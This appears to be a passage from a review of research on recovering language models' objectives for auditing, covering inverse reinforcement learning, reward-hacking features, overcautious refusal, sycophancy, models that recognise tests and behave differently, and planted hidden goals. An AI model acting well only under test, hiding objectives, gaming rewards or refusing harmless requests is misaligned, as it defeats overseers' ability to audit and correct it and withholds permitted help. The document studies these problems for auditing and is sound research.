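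Most work that applies IRL to language models aims to train better models rather than to recover the objective of an existing one. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that IRL-based imitation keeps a model's answers more varied while maintaining performance. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* infers a reward for the steps in experts' written reasoning, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that learn a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. An auditor needs the model's own objective, so a different reward that works well for training is not enough.

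### One token or one answer at a time

Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as an MDP without a reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. The auditor therefore knows the transition probabilities exactly. The discount factor is 1 if length doesn't matter and lower if shorter answers are better. An auditor can't tell from short answers alone whether the model discounts later rewards or has a reward that penalises length.

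Treating each token as an action lets the auditor ask which words earn the reward, but the answer is highly ambiguous. Suppose the discount factor is 1, and we add 5 to the reward for reaching the text "The sky is" and subtract 5 from the reward for every possible next step, including stopping there. Every response that begins with this text gains 5 and then loses it, so the model behaves as before. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't rule out this change, because the change affects only the rewards of states. Cao and colleagues' condition for recovering a state-only reward also fails, since two different beginnings never lead to the same text.

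The auditor can instead treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. Nothing follows the answer, so reward can't shift between steps. For a Boltzmann-rational model, only the reward's scale and an added constant for each prompt remain unknown. But the auditor can't tell which part of an answer earned the reward, and long conversations or tasks with many steps don't fit this description. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are also about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, so the auditor has to assume that similar answers have similar rewards.

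### Two small models trained against toxicity

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to make two models from Pythia, a family of small open language models, less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. They describe the problem token by token but fit the reward to whole outputs.

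Each training pair combined a non-toxic output from the model after training with a toxic output from the model before training. The recovered reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's internal representation of a text. The algorithm adjusted the weights to widen the gap between the two outputs' rewards, with a double penalty when the toxic output scored higher.

The rewards recovered from the 70-million- and 410-million-parameter models told toxic from non-toxic test sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. Adding toxic words to a sentence lowered its reward, and removing them raised it. Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards and measured how often they produced toxic text:

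| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging. The close match for the larger model means little, because even the original reward hardly reduced its toxicity.

A more serious limitation is that each training pair contained one toxic text and one non-toxic text. Almost any method that learns to tell the two apart will learn something about toxicity, whatever the model's objective. An auditor would already have to suspect that toxicity mattered to choose these pairs.

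The recovered reward wasn't unique either. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of it after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight versions for the smaller model performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers see this as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. That is useful for training another model, but an auditor has to identify the objective an existing model already has.

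### A range of objectives instead of one

Several of the same researchers then built a method that tracks all the plausible rewards. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) again treat each answer as a single action and the reward as a weighted sum of features, which come from the model's internal representation of the answer. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the model before training and one from after, and treat the later answer as the winner of a Bradley–Terry comparison.

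Before seeing any answers, the auditor assumes that each weight is probably close to zero. The auditor then uses the comparisons to update this prior to a posterior over the weights, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method. The auditor needs to know which model wrote each answer, but not which answers are toxic.

Bou and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They divided the answers into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. For models trained against toxicity, the final reward picked the right answer in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, two of Meta's open models. For models trained to be helpful, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

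Bou and colleagues measured the remaining ambiguity using the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the range of plausible weights narrows. For the smaller Llama model, it was −196 with one round of inference and −897 with five. They conclude that the five rounds made the objective much easier to identify, although accuracy barely changed, at about 76% with one round and 75% with five.

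But a narrower posterior isn't necessarily more accurate, because extra comparisons normally narrow it in this kind of model even when the model's assumptions are wrong. The figure is also a sum of small changes over many weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so a fall of 701 means the standard deviation of a typical weight shrank by only about 16%. The larger model's figure of −1,285 covers 4,096 weights, so its typical weight is less certain than the smaller model's, although Bou and colleagues take the lower total as evidence that larger models' objectives are easier to identify.

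They also checked whether the posterior could reveal shortcuts, by adding irrelevant keywords to some prompts and trying to detect which outputs came from those prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a toxicity classifier scored 0.55–0.58, the average inferred reward 0.63–0.70, and the uncertainty about the reward 0.86–0.88.

This uncertainty correlated strongly (0.989) with an answer's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the formula, because uncertain weights have a larger effect on answers with more extreme features. The check therefore finds unfamiliar text well, but it could miss a shortcut that is common in the training pairs.

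The last stage of the audit trains the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This is a harder test than accuracy on recorded answers, because training pushes the model towards answers that a faulty reward scores too highly. Passing it shows only that the inferred reward is a good substitute for the true one in training.

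### Comparing a model before and after training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from the rule that predicted how training would change the robot arm's behaviour. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(R/β) and rescales, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Turning this round gives the reward:

R/β = log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt

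Suppose a model apologises in 10% of its answers to some prompt before training and 30% afterwards. The log ratio of the after and before probabilities is ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 for apologising and ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for not apologising, so the formula gives apologising 1.35β more reward. If the model flatters the user in 60% of its answers both before and after training, the formula gives flattery no extra reward. The method therefore recovers what this stage of training encouraged, and it can miss an objective that the model already had.

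Any two models that can produce the same answers define a reward in this way, even if neither has an objective. The ratio alone only restates how the model behaves, as does the logarithm of the maze player's action probabilities. It becomes informative if a reward fitted to some answers also scores other answers correctly.

The probabilities of whole answers are hard to work with, so Beigi and colleagues avoid calculating them. They train a neural network to pick out the trained model's answer when it is mixed with four from the earlier model. The score the network learns to give each answer is the inferred reward.

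One experiment used Llama-2-7B and five known reward models. For each reward model, the researchers trained a language model on the known reward, inferred a reward from its answers, and trained a second language model on the inferred reward. GPT-4 then compared the two language models' answers. A 50% win rate for the second would mean that GPT-4 rated them equally overall.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation with inferred reward | Pairs ranked in the same order | Win rate of the second model |
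|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The correlations are good evidence that the method recovers much of the known reward. It did worst on ArmoRM, which combines several objectives, as a commercial model's training probably does. The win rates are weaker evidence, because reproducing a model's behaviour doesn't require an explicit reward. In another comparison, Beigi and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and it reached a win rate of 49.6%, against 48.1% for their method.

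An explicit reward has the advantage that researchers can break it into parts. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature adds to the reward or subtracts from it. The researchers looked for features that contributed unusually strongly to the reward on known examples of reward hacking. They found 22 such features for a model that had learned to write overlong answers, including features for repetition and unnecessary caveats. For an overcautious model, they found 19, including features for standard refusals.

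The total contribution of these features identified hacked answers with scores of 0.86–0.91, where 0.5 is chance, while simple rules such as measuring length scored 0.58–0.79. Penalising the features also helped to correct the overcautious model, reducing its refusal rate for harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. Its refusal rate for harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

However, the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to find the features. An auditor has to recognise the problem in some answers before the method can explain it, so unexpected kinds of hacking may go unnoticed.

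### When nobody knows the right answer

In these studies, researchers choose the reward model in advance, so they can check the inferred objective against it, much as goals and lost lives provide a check in games. Because this check can show that the inference is wrong, agreement with the known reward model is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the language model's answers.

It is less clear whether the methods would work on a model with an unknown objective. In the experiments, the researchers had a copy of the model from just before the relevant training and knew which reward and training method came next. A commercial model may go through several stages of training with different rewards, and an outside auditor may not have the earlier versions. The formula behind IR3 also assumes that training found the best trade-off between increasing reward and limiting change to the model,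 which real training may not do.

A deeper problem with the standard is that the model may have learned something other than the known reward it was trained on. If a model trained against toxicity has instead learned to avoid rude words, a perfect method would recover a reward for avoiding rude words. That reward would agree less well with the toxicity classifier than would a wrongly inferred reward for avoiding toxicity.

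*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests reporting all the rewards that fit a model's behaviour, then using them to bound the probability of harmful actions in new conditions. This shows uncertainty that a single answer would hide, but the bound would be useless if the rewards represented very different objectives. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose learning a reward from expert data instead of reconstructing it from a trained model. People could then inspect and correct the reward independently of any model trained on it, but a model could still learn a different objective from it.

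### Weighing honesty against kindness

Another approach is to assume that a model balances a few specific values and to estimate only their weights. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model of politeness that psychologists developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thinks of it. The speaker's real opinion is between one and five stars, and the language model chooses which of eight phrases the speaker would use, such as "not amazing".

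The psychological model assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with a total utility of

U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

U_inf is high if the listener can work out the real rating, and U_soc is high if the listener infers a good rating. U_pre is high if the speaker gives the intended impression of how they balance honesty and kindness. A separate number, φ, describes that impression on a scale from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative).

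Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" thinks one star is 90% likely and expects 1.1 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" thinks one star is 30% likely and expects 2.2. U_inf is the logarithm of the probability the listener gives the true rating, so it is −0.11 for "terrible" and −1.20 for "not amazing". U_soc is the expected number of stars. If we leave out U_pre, a speaker who gives each a weight of 0.5 is almost indifferent between the two phrases. A speaker who puts 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness, and who chooses fairly consistently (a multiplier of 4 on utility), says "terrible" 85% of the time. The observer infers the weights from such frequencies.

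Murthy and colleagues applied this to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in the first half of 2025. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that didn't, meaning they gave more weight to seeming informative. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the estimates in the expected directions. This is a useful check because the researchers knew which goal they had asked for. The instructions had much larger effects on the language models than on people.

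When told to make someone feel good, the language models had a low φ, a high weight on appearances, and low weights on actually informing the listener or being kind. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, but had not yet tested the method on models trained to be sycophantic.

They also followed eight training runs, covering every combination of two open models, two sets of feedback data and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method, so an auditor who looks only at the training reward could miss much of what shapes a model's values.

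This approach estimates only a few numbers, so it avoids much of the ambiguity of a flexible reward. But it can't detect a value the researchers left out, and language models may not weigh the same things as people. The fitted model's squared error on new data was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, and beating them doesn't show that these are the right values to measure.

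### A model that can recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model pursues the same objective during an audit as it does in normal use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what an auditor can conclude if this may be false. The central theorem has three assumptions:

- **Finite testing:** the auditor sees the model's behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
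- **Recognisable tests:** the model may respond to some signal that is more common in tests than in normal use, such as the style of the prompts.
- **Hidden differences:** at least two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere.

If these hold, no test of this kind can tell the two objectives apart. The probability of a transcript depends on the tester's questions, the signal and the model's answers, and the model gives each answer in the tests with the same probability under both objectives. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both objectives, so repeating the tests doesn't help.

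The conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, which states that objectives of this kind exist, and would follow from it even if the model couldn't recognise tests. If the model can recognise them, though, the auditor can no longer rely on random sampling. For a model that behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, 1,000 randomly chosen conversations without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This bound doesn't apply to normal use if the model behaves well only in tests.

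Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing a bridge and deadly lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but are there only half the time in normal use. The first agent always avoids the lava, while the second takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In normal use, the failure rates were 0.024% for the first and 48.4% for the second.

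Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset to teach a language model to give different harmless responses depending on whether its instructions mentioned an evaluation. The experiment answers the possible objection that training favours simple behaviour and that a model that acts differently in tests is more complicated. It shows that such behaviour is easy to train deliberately, but not how often it arises when nobody trains for it. The behaviour became unreliable when the instructions used different wording, so an auditor who varied the tests might have noticed something odd.

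Auditors can also make tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro proves that

V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest possible difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and in normal use, and I is the amount of information the signal gives about which of the two the model is in. Suppose the model's only clue lets it guess correctly 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005 nats, the natural unit of information, and V is at most 0.1. A harmful action that never occurs in tests could still occur in up to 10% of normal cases. For a very harmful action this is far too weak a guarantee, and to reduce it to 1%, the model's guesses would have to be right no more than about 50.5% of the time. Studying records of normal use would avoid the difference altogether, but those records may not include the rare situations that matter most.

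### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro favours examining models' internal activity as well as their behaviour. Two models can give the same answers in a test but calculate them differently, and an auditor who can inspect their internal activity may be able to tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current methods are reliable enough to guarantee this.

Researchers can test such methods by planting an objective in a model and checking whether an audit finds it. *LocusRL* (2026) discusses the IRL studies alongside such tests, including audits of deliberately concealed goals. A planted objective is a better standard for judging these methods than a training reward if the researchers first confirm that the model acts on it.

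*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (July 2026) describes an experiment with three planted objectives. The researchers trained versions of Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert brand, to argue that the planets move on epicycles, as Ptolemy believed, or to advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The models pursued these objectives on certain prompts and behaved normally on others.

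The researchers then compared each model's internal activity with features found in a panel of other models, and searched for new features in the activity that the existing ones couldn't explain. The new features were 5 to 22 times as active in answers that displayed the planted objective as in ordinary ones. Suppressing them reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of the relevant answers to none, and didn't introduce it into other answers. This is strong evidence that the features help to cause the behaviour.

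However, the researchers knew which prompts would bring out each objective, and they looked for the features in complete answers where the model was already acting on that objective. Suppressing the features only while the model read the prompt had no effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an auditor could find an objective while the model is behaving normally, which is the case Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes.
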